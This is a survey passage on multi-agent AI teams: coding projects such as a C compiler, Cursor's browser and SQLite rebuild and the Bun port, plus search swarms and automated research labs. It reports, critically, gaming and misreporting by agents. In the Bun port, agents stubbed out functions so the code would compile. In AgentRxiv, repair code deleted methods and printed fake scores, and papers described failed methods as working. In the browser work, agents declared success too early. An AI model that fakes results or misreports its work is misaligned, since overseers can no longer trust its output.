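Developers have also put teams of agents on software projects that ran for days or weeks. Most published accounts are case reports by the companies involved, describing what a developer tried and what they changed when it failed. None of the four projects below compared different numbers of agents on the same task, so they can't show how much each extra agent added. They are more useful as evidence of what stops a large team from making progress.

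### A C compiler written by 16 agents

*Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (Carlini, February 2026) describes how Carlini had 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 write a compiler, a program that translates code (here in the language C) into instructions a processor can run. Carlini works at Anthropic, which makes the model. The goal was for the compiler to compile the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. Over two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, the agents wrote 100,000 lines of Rust code for just under $20,000.

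The team had no orchestrator, and its agents couldn't message one another. To claim a task, an agent added a text file named after the task to a shared folder. If two agents claimed the same task, Git made the second one choose another. Each agent worked in its own copy of the project, merged in the others' changes, uploaded the result and deleted its text file. The harness then started a new session with an empty context window. Merge conflicts were frequent, but Carlini reports that the agents could resolve them.

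Carlini put most of his effort into the tests and other feedback, because the agents would work towards whatever the tests measured. He kept the test output to a few lines so that it didn't fill the context window. He also added a fast mode that ran a random 1% or 10% of the tests. Each agent's sample stayed the same from run to run, so the agent could tell when it had broken something. The samples differed between agents and together covered all the tests.

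At first the work was easy to divide, because each agent could pick a different failing test. Once the compiler passed 99% of the tests, each agent tried to compile a different open-source program. The Linux kernel was harder to divide because it is one huge program. Every agent ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' fixes, so having 16 agents didn't help.

Carlini's solution relied on GCC, an established compiler. Each time, the harness used GCC to compile most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, and the new compiler for the rest. If the kernel failed, the bug was in the files the new compiler had compiled, and the agent could narrow it down by compiling some of those with GCC instead.

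A hypothetical example shows why this made the work parallel again. Suppose the new compiler mistranslates ten of the kernel's files, and each agent uses it on a random tenth of all files. An agent's build then contains exactly one mistranslated file 39% of the time. Two agents with one such file each have the same one only 10% of the time, so most of these agents can fix different bugs. The method misses bugs that appear only when two specific files are combined, and Carlini needed a further search to find those.

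The finished compiler could build Linux for three families of processor, but it had serious limitations. Linux needs a small piece of 16-bit code to start on x86 processors. The compiler's version of that code took up over 60 kilobytes, above the 32-kilobyte limit, so it used GCC for that part. Its assembler and linker, which turn the compiler's output into a runnable program, were still buggy. The programs it produced were less efficient than GCC's, even with all of GCC's optimisations switched off.

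Carlini tried hard to remove several of these limits, but new features and fixes kept breaking existing features. He thinks the project had nearly reached the limits of the model's abilities. If so, more agents might not have helped much. The previous model, Opus 4.5, had produced a compiler that passed large test suites but couldn't compile any large project.

### Four designs for a browser team

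Cursor's browser project, FastRender, began with a single agent that lost track of the work and declared success far too early. *Towards self-driving codebases* (Lin) describes the search for a team of agents that would produce ten times as much useful output when given ten times as much computation.

In the first design, all agents had equal status. They coordinated through one shared file that listed what each agent was doing, and a lock allowed only one agent to edit it at a time. Agents held the lock too long, failed to release it or edited the file without it. Twenty agents slowed to the throughput of one to three and spent most of their time waiting.

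A single lock sets a ceiling on team size. Suppose each task requires an agent to hold the lock for h minutes and work without it for w minutes. One agent finishes a task every h + w minutes, while even an unlimited team can finish only one every h minutes. The team is therefore worth at most

(h + w) / h

agents. If the lock was the only bottleneck, a throughput of three agents or fewer means that agents held it for at least a third of the time each task took. Adding a twenty-first agent would only have made the queue longer.

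Lin then removed the lock. Any agent could now read the file, and an edit failed if the file had changed since the agent read it. This reduced the waiting, but the agents chose small, safe changes, and none took on the difficult parts of the browser.

The second design had a planner, an executor that led the workers, and a judge that decided whether another round was needed. It had to wait for its slowest worker and couldn't easily change the plan partway through. In the third design, the executor also did the planning. With so many duties, it stopped launching workers, did some of the work itself, and declared the project finished too early.

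The final design split up these duties. A root planner divides the goal into tasks and can hand whole areas to subplanners, which can do the same. Planners write no code. Each worker completes one task in its own copy of the project and reports back to the planner that created it. Workers don't communicate with each other.

Lin had also added an integrator, an agent that checked and merged everyone's work. With hundreds of workers, it became a bottleneck, so he removed it and let workers merge their own code.

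Requiring error-free code before every commit (a saved set of changes) stalled the team in a similar way. One typo could block everyone, and many agents left their tasks to fix it and got in one another's way. Lin dropped the rule and accepted a small rate of errors, which he says stayed stable. Carlini instead tightened the checks on new commits late in his project because the agents kept breaking working features. Team size could explain why different rules suited the two projects. If 1% of commits contain an error that blocks everyone, a team making 20 commits an hour has to stop about once every five hours. At its peak of about 1,000 commits an hour, Cursor's team would have to stop about every six minutes.

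The final design ran for about a week without human intervention. In an interview reported in *Wilson Lin on FastRender* (Willison, 2026), Lin says it peaked at about 2,000 agents, with around 300 on each machine. Cursor had split the browser into separate streams of work, each with its own harness and machine, so the agents were closer to several teams of 300 than to one team of 2,000.

Hardware also limited the team's output. Hundreds of agents compiling code on one machine overloaded its disk. In a later run, the code was split into many packages that could be compiled separately, which reduced waiting and raised throughput several times over. Lin reports that token throughput grew in proportion to the number of agents, but gives no figures for how the browser's quality changed with team size.

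### Outside assessments of the browser

When Cursor announced the browser, the project's automatic checks were failing and it had no build instructions. A few days later, the developer and blogger Simon Willison followed newly added instructions and got a working browser window. According to Willison (2026), Google's home page and his own website were legible and mostly correct, with obvious display errors. JavaScript, which many websites need for interactive features, didn't work because an agent had switched it off while others were still building support for it.

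The agents also didn't write the whole browser "from scratch". They used Taffy, an existing library, for some of the page layout. One agent added QuickJS, an existing JavaScript engine, so that it wouldn't have to wait for the agents writing a new one. Lin told Willison that his instructions hadn't specified which parts the agents had to write themselves.

Software Improvement Group's *We analyzed the code of Cursor's AI-built browser FastRender* (2026) gives the most systematic criticism. The firm, which sells software for analysing code, rated the browser's maintainability at 1.3 out of 5, in the bottom 5% of the systems it sees. It estimates that changes would take about four times as long as in a system rated 4. It gave the architecture 2.1 out of 5 because its parts depended too heavily on one another. R&D World quotes Gregory Terzian, who helps maintain the browser engine Servo, calling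 the code "a tangle of spaghetti".

The firm also calculates that people would need about 110 years of labour to write this much code. That figure is a poor measure of the code's value, and the amount of code is uncertain. R&D World counted 3.16 million lines of Rust in the project, but this includes other people's libraries, test material and the agents' scratch files. Willison puts the agents' own output at about 1.6 million lines. Software Improvement Group cites an estimate that the agents used 10 to 20 trillion tokens, which would have cost several million dollars at list prices.

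Those totals look less impressive beside a much smaller project. A developer known as embedding-shapes, annoyed by the publicity, used one agent to build a basic browser in three days, in 20,000 lines of Rust. Willison (2026), in *One Human + One Agent = One Browser From Scratch*, found that it displayed his blog with everything in the right place except one missing image. The comparison is loose, because a skilled person guided that agent and nobody scored the two browsers on the same tests. Even so, it suggests that much of the larger team's code wasn't needed for what its browser could visibly do.

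Cursor had presented the browser as an experiment, and Lin later wrote that it "fell far short of polished software".

### Rebuilding SQLite with an old and a new harness

Cursor's next report, Lin's *Agent swarms and the new model economics*, includes a comparison, which the browser project lacked. In summer 2026, the company ran its old harness and a redesigned one on the same task, with the same models and the same amount of time. The teams had to rebuild SQLite, a widely used database program, from its 835-page manual, without access to the original program, its source code, its tests or the internet.

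The score was the share of several million test queries that the new database answered correctly. The agents didn't know that the test suite existed, and Cursor's staff checked the code for cheating afterwards. Two of the four model combinations used a single model in every role, and the other two used a strong model to plan and Cursor's cheaper Composer 2.5 to do the work.

| Measure | Old harness | New harness |
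|---|---|---|
| Score at four hours, range over model combinations | 11–77% | 73–85% |
| Commits in the first two hours (Grok 4.5) | 68,000 | about 970 |
| Merge conflicts (Grok 4.5) | over 70,000 | under 1,000 |
| Conflicts in the most contested file (Grok 4.5) | 7,771 | 47 |
| Separate code packages (Grok 4.5) | 54 | 9 |
| Lines of engine code (Fable 5 planning) | 64,305 | 9,908 |
| Lines of engine code (Opus 4.8 planning) | 19,013 | 4,645 |

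The new harness scored higher with every combination of models. The difference was clearest when Grok 4.5 did all the work. Under the old harness, the team made more than nine commits a second and had more conflicts than commits. It built three separate SQL packages, and 1,173 agents edited the same file. Cursor paused the run at about two hours. Under the new harness, the team made roughly one commit every seven seconds and reached 80% after four hours.

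The failing run made 70 times as many commits as the successful one, so commit counts were a misleading measure of productivity. Lines of code were misleading too. With Fable 5 as planner, both harnesses eventually passed the whole suite, but the old one needed more than six times as much code. Cursor had built a new version control system to handle about 1,000 commits a second, but the successful Grok run used a tiny fraction of that capacity.

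Lin names five coordination failures and describes a fix for each:

| Failure | What happened | Fix |
|---|---|---|
| Split-brain design | Planners unaware of each other built the same thing in different ways | Planners make design decisions themselves and never leave the same question to two branches |
| Contention between planners | Planners with conflicting ideas kept reversing each other's changes | Agents record decisions in shared documents, and a reconciler merges documents that contradict each other |
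| Merge conflicts | Workers overwrote other agents' changes or abandoned their own | A neutral agent resolves the conflict |
| Megafiles | Many agents each added a little to the same file until it became huge | Workers flag the file, the harness blocks changes to it, and another agent splits it up |
| Ossification | Agents avoided changing core code even when it needed changing | An agent may break core code if it explains why, and agents whose code stops compiling read the explanation and adapt |

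The new harness also uses several kinds of reviewer. Some see a worker's whole transcript, some only its output and some only the code, and some run on different models. Lin suspects this variety contributed a lot to the quality of the result. The theory of correlated votes gives a reason to expect this, since reviewers with different information are less likely to miss the same mistake.

Cursor introduced these changes together, so the results can't show which of them mattered. Lin reports no repeated runs. The company also chose a task its old harness had already struggled with, so the improvement may be smaller on other tasks. The test suite checks only the answers to queries, not other important features of a database such as speed and recovery after a crash.

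The new harness didn't work with every model either. Cursor wanted to include GPT-5.6 Sol but dropped it after its agents fell into runaway spirals, apparently because the model followed emphasised wording in the prompts too literally. Zhan and colleagues ran up to 1,024 agents on the same model, so the problem was probably the combination of model and harness.

### Where to use the cheaper model

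The SQLite runs cost between $1,339, with Opus 4.8 as the planner and Composer 2.5 as the worker, and $10,565, with GPT-5.5 in both roles. Most of the difference came from the workers, which cost $411 in the first run and $9,373 in the second. Lin concludes that only a few moments in a large project need a top model, mainly the first division of the work and the design decisions.

Using fewer tokens for planning can raise the total cost, though. As a planner, Fable 5 used far fewer tokens than Opus 4.8 and cost slightly less, but its workers used several times as many tokens, which made the whole run substantially more expensive.

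Samway and colleagues reached almost the opposite conclusion about workers. On ProgramBench, they let a strong lead agent use cheap workers to plan, to write code or to check it. Cheap planners produced 47.5% of an all-strong team's gain for 13.9% of its extra cost. Teams whose cheap workers wrote code scored lower than a single strong agent.

The two groups disagree less than they seem to, because they use "planning" differently. Samway and colleagues' planning workers explored the original program and reported what they found, and the strong lead then made the decisions and wrote the code. In both systems, a strong model decided on the design. The remaining disagreement is about whether a cheap model can write the code. Cursor's workers had a complete manual, which the planners turned into detailed instructions. On Commit0, a benchmark that supplies the file layout and the tests, Samway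 and colleagues also found that workers were most useful for writing code. Composer 2.5 may also be better at programming than the cheap model they used.

### Porting Bun from Zig to Rust

Bun is a program for running JavaScript, with more than 22 million downloads a month. In May 2026, its creator, Sumner, used agents to translate all 535,496 lines of its Zig code into Rust, a language that prevents many common memory errors. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) reports that the work took 11 days and cost about $165,000 at list prices. Sumner works at Anthropic, which owns Bun, and used an early version of the company's Claude Fable 5 model.

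Before the agents started, Sumner spent about three hours with Claude on a guide to translating common patterns. Agents then worked out how each piece of data should be handled in Rust, and he tested the process on three files before applying it to all 1,448. For each file, one agent wrote the translation, two reviewers looked for reasons it was wrong, and another agent applied their corrections. The reviewers saw only the changed code, without the first agent's reasoning.

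The full run went wrong within about two minutes. The agents shared a working folder, and one of them ran a Git command that sets aside all unfinished changes, including everyone else's. Another restored a set of changes, and a third discarded everything that hadn't been saved. Giving every agent a separate copy would have filled the disk, so Sumner banned all Git commands except those that save specific files, and divided the agents among four folders. At the peak, about 64 agents were running, 16 in each folder.

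The agents wrote up to 1,300 lines a minute at this stage, and none of the code worked yet. The Rust compiler then listed about 16,000 errors. The harness grouped them by package and file and divided them among the agents. Some agents, told to make everything compile, replaced troublesome functions with empty placeholders. Sumner stopped this by telling the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a long explanation.

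Bun's existing tests were more demanding. They were written in TypeScript, so they could run unchanged on the new version, and they made over a million separate checks. Two days after the first full test run, the number of failing test files had fallen from 972 to 23. Sumner merged the translation when every test passed on all six platforms, with none deleted or skipped.

Kelley (2026), in *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite*, asks why anyone should trust those tests. Kelley created Zig, and his post is hostile to Sumner personally, but the question is fair. The old version had many bugs that its tests hadn't caught, so the same tests could also miss bugs in a million new lines. Sumner's own figures support this, since the translation passed every test but still introduced 19 known regressions, all since fixed. One came from a necessary step written inside a check. Zig runs the code inside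 such a check in every build, but Rust leaves it out of release builds, so the step was silently skipped.

The tests are still good evidence that the translation preserved the behaviour they cover, and the new version has been used widely since. Sumner reports that Claude Code has run on it since June, and Willison (2026) confirmed this by finding the names of 563 Rust files in his copy of Claude Code. The port also fixed 128 known bugs in the previous release. Sumner's port was less autonomous than the browser, because he watched the agents for most of the 11 days and changed their instructions when something went wrong.

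### Specifications and tests

Thoughtworks (2026), a technology consultancy, points out that the compiler and the browser both had detailed specifications, and that the compiler also had thorough tests. Ordinary product development rarely starts with either. The later projects had the same advantage, since SQLite had a long manual and Bun had a complete working version to translate.

Tests divide the work as well as measure the result. A failing test or a compiler error is a small task that one agent can claim, complete and check alone, so the number of agents a project can use depends on how many separate failures it has at the time. When Bun had 16,000 compiler errors, each of its 64 agents had 250 to work on. When 23 test files were still failing, the same team would have had almost three agents for each file. The kernel was an extreme case, because all 16 agents could see only one failure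 until Carlini found a way to separate the bugs. The benefit of extra agents can therefore shrink during a single project, even if the agents coordinate perfectly.

The browser had written standards and some reference images, but Cursor published no test score for it, and of the four projects it drew the harshest outside criticism. That fits the idea that large teams need good tests. But the browser was also extremely ambitious and Cursor's first attempt at this scale, which could also explain the criticism.

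### Whether coding teams need a hierarchy

Lin concluded from the browser project that a team of equal agents doesn't work and needs a planner. Zhan and colleagues concluded the opposite from *Agensh*, in which up to 1,024 workers chose their own tasks. Carlini's 16 agents had no orchestrator either, although he gave a few of them special jobs such as removing duplicate code.

Part of the conflict comes from how agents claimed their work. Cursor's equal agents all had to edit one file protected by a single lock. Carlini's agents created a separate file for each task, and Zhan and colleagues' workers added their claims to a running record, so neither group had to queue to claim a task.

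Cursor's agents still avoided hard tasks after Lin removed the lock, so locks can't explain that behavior. Better models may account for some of the difference, since Lin used models from late 2025 and the other two teams used later ones. Feedback may matter too, because an agent that can run the original pandoc or a compiler test quickly finds out whether a risky change worked, while a browser agent often had to interpret a written standard. Lin also gave his equal agents as little direction as possible, whereas Zhan and colleagues' prompt set out a full cycle of claiming, building, checking and merging.

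A hierarchy alone doesn't prevent these problems. Cursor's old harness had planners and workers when it produced 70,000 conflicts on SQLite, and planners with no information about each other duplicated work much as agents of equal rank would. A single lead can also become overloaded. Samway and colleagues found that adding code-writing workers stopped helping beyond four, because they spread the program over more files that the lead then had to integrate. Adding workers that only explored and planned kept raising the score.

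The two approaches have also become more alike. Both give each worker a private copy of the code and keep a shared written record for later agents. Neither sends all finished work through one agent. Cursor removed its integrator and now has neutral agents settle conflicts, while several workers in the 1,024-agent team began to specialise in merging.

It is unclear whether a large team works better with or without an orchestrator. Zhan and colleagues measured scores at several team sizes but didn't test an orchestrator. Lin tried both arrangements on the browser but published no scores for either. Neither has compared the two with the same model, task and number of agents.

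## Systems in which a lead agent directs search agents

Searching for information is easier to divide among agents than programming, because agents that only read can't overwrite or break one another's work. Anthropic and the Chinese company Moonshot AI offer research systems in which an orchestrator, or "lead agent", sends workers, or "subagents", to search.

### One query from start to finish

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) gives the example of a request to identify every board member of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. The lead agent makes a plan and saves it outside its context window, because the harness cuts off the context at 200,000 tokens. It then starts several subagents, each with its own context window and its own part of the task, such as a few of the companies. They search at the same time, and each may read many pages but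 returns only its findings. The lead agent combines the findings, starts more subagents if something is missing, and writes the answer. A separate agent adds the citations.

Anthropic reports that this system found the correct names, while a single agent searching step by step failed. Suppose there are 70 companies and finding each company's board members takes 10,000 tokens of web pages. A single agent would have to read 700,000 tokens, far more than fits in its context window. Ten subagents would read 70,000 each, and if each returned a list of 2,000 tokens, the lead agent would read only 20,000.

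Wide searches like this one suit a team because no part depends on another. Moonshot's Kimi site gives a similar example in which 100 subagents each look for the top three YouTube creators in a different niche. A team helps less when each step needs the result of the one before. To find out who taught the author of an unnamed novel, for example, an agent has to identify the novel first. Until it does, agents assigned to the later steps have nothing to search for.

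### Anthropic's results and early failures

On Anthropic's internal test, a team with Claude Opus 4 as lead agent and the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 as subagents scored 90.2% higher than Opus 4 alone. This is a relative gain, and Anthropic doesn't report either score or the number of questions. If the test has a maximum score, Opus 4 alone can't have scored more than 53% of it.

The comparison doesn't appear to have controlled for token use. In Anthropic's data, single agents used about four times as many tokens as a chat and multi-agent systems used about 15 times as many, so a multi-agent system used nearly four times as many as a single agent.

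In early versions, some lead agents started 50 subagents for a simple query, and some subagents kept searching for sources that didn't exist or distracted one another with updates. Vague instructions also led subagents to duplicate searches. When a lead agent asked for research on "the semiconductor shortage", one subagent investigated the car industry's 2021 chip crisis while two others both investigated supply chains in 2025.

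Anthropic now has the lead agent give each subagent an objective, an output format and clear limits. The prompt also calls for one agent to find a simple fact, two to four subagents for a comparison, and more than ten for complex research. Starting three to five subagents at once, each using several tools in parallel, cut research time by up to 90% on complex queries.

The lead agent has to wait for every subagent in a batch to finish before it can continue, so larger batches are more likely to be delayed. If each subagent has a 5% chance of getting stuck, a batch of three is delayed 14% of the time and a batch of 20 is delayed 64% of the time.

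### How Moonshot trained its swarm

Anthropic improved its team of agents mainly by rewriting prompts. Moonshot instead trained the lead agent with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and training makes the behaviour that earned high rewards more likely (*Kimi K2.5*, 2026). K2.5 can start up to 100 subagents, which together take up to 1,500 steps.

Training changed only the lead agent. The subagents were fixed copies of earlier versions of the model. If both had been learning, the reward wouldn't have shown whether a wrong answer came from the lead agent's plan or a subagent's search.

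The reward had three parts:

r = λ₁ · r_parallel + λ₂ · r_finish + r_perf.

The first term rewards starting subagents, because an untrained lead agent tends to do everything itself, which Moonshot calls "serial collapse". That reward alone would encourage a lead agent to start many useless subagents, so r_finish rewards subtasks that subagents complete. The last term, r_perf, measures how good the final result is. The weights on the other two terms, λ₁ and λ₂, shrank to zero during training, so by the end the reward depended only on the final result.

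Moonshot also limited the number of "critical steps", which are the steps on the longest path through the task. For each stage of the work, the count adds the lead agent's own steps to those of the slowest subagent:

critical steps = Σₜ (S_main,ₜ + maxᵢ S_sub,ᵢ,ₜ).

If a lead agent uses one step to start ten subagents, each subagent takes 20 steps, and the lead agent uses one more step to answer, the total is 202 steps, but only 22 are critical. If one subagent takes 60 steps instead, 62 are critical, and adding ten more subagents doesn't lower that number unless they take over part of the longest job. The number of critical steps is therefore lower when work is divided evenly, but it doesn't include the steps of extra subagents that finish no later than the slowest one.

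The 2026 survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* found no other commercial system whose developer had disclosed training the lead agent with reinforcement learning. It also noted that outsiders can't fully reproduce Moonshot's training.

### The swarm's scores and speed

Moonshot tested the swarm on BrowseComp, a set of questions whose answers are hard to find, and WideSearch, which requires compiling large tables of facts. The WideSearch score is item F1, which combines the share of returned entries that are correct with the share of required entries that the system found. The table also includes K2.6, the model that followed in April 2026, with figures from Kimi's announcement. "Context management" means the harness deletes old material when the context window fills, so the agent can keep working.

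| Test | Model | One agent | One agent with context management | Swarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp | K2.5 | 60.6% | 74.9% | 78.4% |
| BrowseComp | K2.6 | not given | 83.2% | 86.3% |
| WideSearch | K2.5 | 72.7% | not given | 79.0% |
| WideSearch | K2.6 | not given | 80.8% | not given |
| Moonshot's own swarm test | K2.5 | 41.6% | not given | 58.3% |

The swarm scored higher in every direct comparison, but its largest gain over a single agent with context management was only 3.5 points. Three months of progress on the model raised scores more than the subagents did, since a single K2.6 agent beat the K2.5 swarm on both public tests. The swarm gained almost 17 points on Moonshot's own test, but Moonshot designed that test to reward parallel work, with tasks such as reading more than 100 documents, so the result is weak evidence about ordinary searches.

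Moonshot also reports that on WideSearch the swarm reached a given score 3 to 4.5 times as fast as one agent, with larger speedups at higher scores. Kimi's launch post describes the same range as a reduction in critical steps, which "translates" into time savings of up to 4.5 times. Users would see the full saving only if each step took no longer in a swarm than with a single agent.

K2.6 raised the limits to 300 subagents and 4,000 steps. Kimi's product page *Agent Swarm* still lists a speed-up of about 4.5 times, so tripling the maximum number of subagents didn't raise the advertised speed-up. Most tasks may never use that many.

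An outside test also suggests that the number of subagents is a poor predictor of speed. *SwarmBench* (2026) compared models as lead agents and found that K2.5 ran the most work in parallel but saved no more time than Claude Sonnet 4.6. Savings depended on whether the lead agent avoided duplicate work and waiting.

### How much of the gain comes from extra tokens

Anthropic thinks teams do better mostly because they can use more tokens on a problem than one agent can. In its analysis of BrowseComp, token use alone explained 80% of the variance in performance. Adding the number of tool calls and the choice of model raised this to 95%.

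The 80% figure is a correlation, and Anthropic doesn't say which systems or budgets it compared, so the figure doesn't mean that 80% of a team's advantage comes from tokens. It also can't show how well one agent would do with a team's tokens, because a single agent's context window fills up before it can use them all.

Moonshot's BrowseComp scores are better evidence because context management removes that obstacle. Context management raised a single K2.5 agent's score by 14.3 points, about four-fifths of the swarm's 17.8-point gain. Zarov and colleagues found that one agent achieved a similar share of a trained team's gain when allowed to write as much as the team. Moonshot gives no token totals with its scores, so the swarm's remaining 3.5 points could come from teamwork or from still more tokens.

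Context limits also help explain why the swarm's gain over a plain single agent was much larger on BrowseComp than on WideSearch, although wide searches should suit a swarm better. On WideSearch, the single K2.5 agent had no context management and failed any task that exceeded its context window, so some of the swarm's 6.3-point gain there may also come from extra context. If so, larger windows should reduce a swarm's advantage. Kimi K3, released in July 2026, has a window of a million tokens, about four times the size of K2.5's.

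A team doesn't always use more tokens than one agent. A model rereads its whole context at every step, so the cost of a long search grows with roughly the square of its length. If each step adds 1,000 tokens, one agent taking 100 steps reads about 5 million tokens in total, while ten agents taking ten steps each read about 550,000. (The saving in money is smaller, because companies usually charge less for text that a model has just read.)

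*Beyond Sequential Interaction* (2026) tested agents on 233 tasks that involved operating a computer through its screen, including some web searches. A planner with five workers completed 46.4% of the tasks, compared with 33.5% for the best single agent, and used less than half as many tokens. The team also scored 18.5 points higher than a single agent running Seed-1.8, the model its workers used. But on tasks where the team and the Seed-1.8 agent had the same outcome, the team used more tokens.

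### A curve for one to ten subagents

Moonshot's published scores compare one agent with a swarm, so they don't show how performance changes with the number of subagents. Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *WideSeek-R1*, measured this with up to ten subagents. They used Qwen3-4B, a small open model, and trained the lead agent and the subagents together, giving them all the same reward. Their item F1 scores on WideSearch were:

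| Model | One agent | Lead agent with subagents |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20.1% | 31.2% |
| After training | 28.1% | 40.0% |

Before training, the team's score rose with more subagents, then fell at ten. Xu and colleagues suggest that the lead agent couldn't sort out conflicting reports. After training, the score kept rising up to ten subagents, the most that training had allowed at once. An inverted U can therefore reflect how well the lead agent combines results, and training can move the peak. The experiment doesn't show whether the trained team would keep improving with more than ten subagents.

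The trained team's item F1 was nearly as high as that of a single agent using DeepSeek-R1, which has almost 170 times as many parameters and scored 41.3%. But item F1 counts each correct entry separately, and the trained team got the whole table right only 0.4% of the time.

The turn budgets were also far from equal. In training, the lead agent could start ten subagents in each of ten turns, and each subagent could take 20 turns, or up to 2,000 subagent turns in total. The trained single agent could take 50 turns. Xu and colleagues found that giving an untrained single agent more turns soon stopped helping, which they attribute to its fixed context window. They don't report a test with context management, which greatly helped the single K2.5 agent.

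### Cognition's case against parallel agents

Walden Yan of Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, published *Don't Build Multi-Agents* in June 2025, a day before Anthropic described its system. In *Multi-Agents*, Yan (2026) restates that article's main objection, which is that every action carries implicit decisions and agents working in parallel make conflicting decisions.

For example, if one agent stores dates as text and another writes code that expects numbers, each part may look fine on its own but the program will fail. The agents wouldn't tell each other about these choices because they made them implicitly. Yan advised sharing as much context as possible between agents and argued that most developers shouldn't build multi-agent systems at all.

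The mismatched defaults in Khatua and colleagues' tests and the duplicated designs in Cursor's old harness support the objection.

The objection is weaker for search, because two subagents that choose different sources don't break each other's work, and the lead agent can resolve the disagreement when it writes the answer. Subagents can still make incompatible choices, such as when one lists current board members and another lists last year's. Anthropic and Cognition disagreed less than the titles of their posts suggest, since Anthropic also warned that most coding tasks offer less parallel work than research does. Yan notes that both companies saw read-only agents as the first good use of teams.

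### What Cognition now recommends

By April 2026, Yan had changed his mind about some teams of agents. He credits newer models, which are better at using tools, recognising the limits of their context and summarising it for others. Cognition's largest customers had also increased their use of Devin about eightfold in six months, which made planning and reviewing the agents' work a bottleneck. Higher costs made it attractive to combine cheap and expensive models.

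Yan now recommends teams in which only one agent writes and the others advise. In one such team, a reviewer agent checks Devin's code. It finds an average of two bugs per pull request, about 58% of them severe, although Yan doesn't say how many of its warnings are false.

The reviewer works best when it shares no context with the agent that wrote the code, which is the opposite of the 2025 advice. Yan attributes this to the reviewer's short, clean context, which helps it notice more and keeps it from inheriting the coding agent's assumptions. The coding agent, which knows the user's instructions, then decides which findings to act on. Much of the benefit may come from the fresh context, so a single agent that cleared its context and reread the code might find many of the same bugs.

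In a second arrangement, the writer can call a stronger model for help, which Cognition calls a "smart friend". This worked poorly when the writer was Cognition's own smaller model, SWE-1.5, which chose poorly when to call for help and what to request. It worked better when both were leading models with different strengths, such as Claude and GPT.

Devin can also act as a manager that divides a large project among other copies of Devin. This loosens the single-writer rule, since several copies may write different parts at once. Yan reports that managers gave instructions that were too detailed given how little information they had about the code, and acted as if the other copies had the same information. Copies also didn't share important findings with each other unless Cognition set them up to do so.

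Yan still considers large, loosely organised swarms "mostly a distraction". He argues that the browser and compiler projects had simple, checkable goals, which most real software lacks. Zhan and colleagues' 1,024 agents worked without a manager, but they also had a checkable goal, so their results don't show whether such a swarm would work on ordinary software.

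## Groups of agents that do scientific research

A research agent has to propose something new, test it and judge whether the test was good enough, whereas a search agent looks for published facts. Developers have built teams of agents for all of this work, but most have tried only one team size and compared it with people, an earlier method or the underlying model alone. Their results show what a team can achieve, but seldom whether a smaller team would have done as well.

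### One laboratory against three

Schmidgall and Moor (2025), in *AgentRxiv*, compared one automated laboratory with three. Each laboratory is a team of agents with roles such as PhD student, postdoc, engineer and professor. The team reads the literature, plans an experiment, writes and runs the code, and writes a paper. AgentRxiv is a server where laboratories post these papers and search for earlier ones.

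The laboratories had to find prompting methods that would raise the score of GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, on MATH-500, a set of 500 maths problems. The model scored 70.2% without any special method.

| Arrangement | Papers written | Best score | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One laboratory that can't read its earlier papers | 40 | 73.8% | not given |
| One laboratory that can | 40 | 78.2% | $92.0 |
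| Three laboratories that read one another's papers | 120 | 79.8% | $279.6 |

The largest gain, 4.4 points, came from letting a single laboratory read its own earlier work, which is a benefit of memory, not collaboration. Adding two more laboratories tripled the cost and raised the best score by 1.6 points, or eight problems out of 500. Some of that increase could be luck, because the best of 120 attempts will usually beat the best of 40 even if all methods are equally good. If scores varied by chance with a standard deviation of two points, the expected difference between the two best scores would be about 0.8 points.

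Three further runs of a single laboratory, which give a fairer comparison, averaged 77.4%, while the three laboratories that shared papers averaged 78.7%. If the further runs were equally long, sharing papers added 1.3 percentage points for about the same amount of work.

The gain in speed was larger. The sharing laboratories reached 76.2% after seven papers, and the single laboratory reached it after 23. If the seven papers are per laboratory, the three laboratories had written a total of about 21, so they needed almost as much work as the single laboratory. But at the average time per paper, they took about 10 hours, while the single laboratory took about 29.

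The single laboratory's best method has the model follow several lines of reasoning and combine them according to its confidence. Schmidgall and Moor note that it resembles self-consistency, so part of the improvement probably comes from using more computation on each problem. The method also helped on other tests, raising GPT-4o mini's score on medical exam questions from 74.9% to 81.6%, so the MATH-500 result wasn't just luck.

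Some papers reported results that the experiments hadn't produced. When code failed, the laboratory's repair program sometimes deleted the core of the method to get rid of the error, and some programs printed realistic scores without running the experiment. In other cases, a laboratory planned to vary a setting that the model didn't support. The repair program removed the setting, and the paper described the method as if it had worked. Schmidgall and Moor suspect that their scoring system encouraged false results by favouring papers with impressive numbers.

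The researchers checked the code and output by hand before reporting any score. These checks matter more when laboratories share papers, because a false result can mislead every laboratory that reads it. Three laboratories also produce three times as many papers to check as one.

### Teams with specialist roles

Other research systems give their agents different jobs. In the Virtual Lab, which Swanson and colleagues described in *Nature* in 2025, agents with expertise in fields such as chemistry and biology worked with human scientists. According to Schmidgall and Moor, the team designed new nanobodies (small antibody fragments) to bind to the virus that causes COVID-19, and these showed promise in laboratory tests. Laboratory tests are much stronger evidence that a design works than another model's approval, but they don't show how many agents were needed to produce the design.

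Google's Co-Scientist, by Gottweis and colleagues, proposes scientific hypotheses. *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (2025) describes a supervisor that gives tasks to five kinds of agent:

- Generation agents propose hypotheses, sometimes by simulating a debate.
- Reflection agents review them.
- Ranking agents compare hypotheses in pairs and update their Elo ratings, a system borrowed from chess.
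- Evolution agents develop the five highest-rated hypotheses further.
- Meta-review agents summarise the feedback and write the final overview.

*Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey, notes that laboratory tests supported some of the system's hypotheses, but warns that in such a tournament one model is grading another. Extra computation allows more matches, which makes the ranking more stable. As with voting, however, the ranking converges on what the judge prefers, which may not be the hypothesis most likely to be true. The survey also describes VirSci, a simulated team of scientists that reportedly produced more novel ideas than a single agent, though novelty does not show that an idea is correct.

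In May 2026, Google's *AI co-mathematician* solved 23 of 48 problems (48%) on Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics. This was a record at the time. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the model it uses, scored 19% by itself. Epoch AI, which runs the test, entered the problems and collected the answers without showing them to the developers.

The difference is too large to be easily explained by chance. But the developers attribute it to the combination of parallel lines of investigation, compulsory reviews and extra tools. The comparison with the bare model can't separate their effects, and it doesn't show how well one agent would do with the same tools and as much computation.

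### Nine agents on one alignment problem

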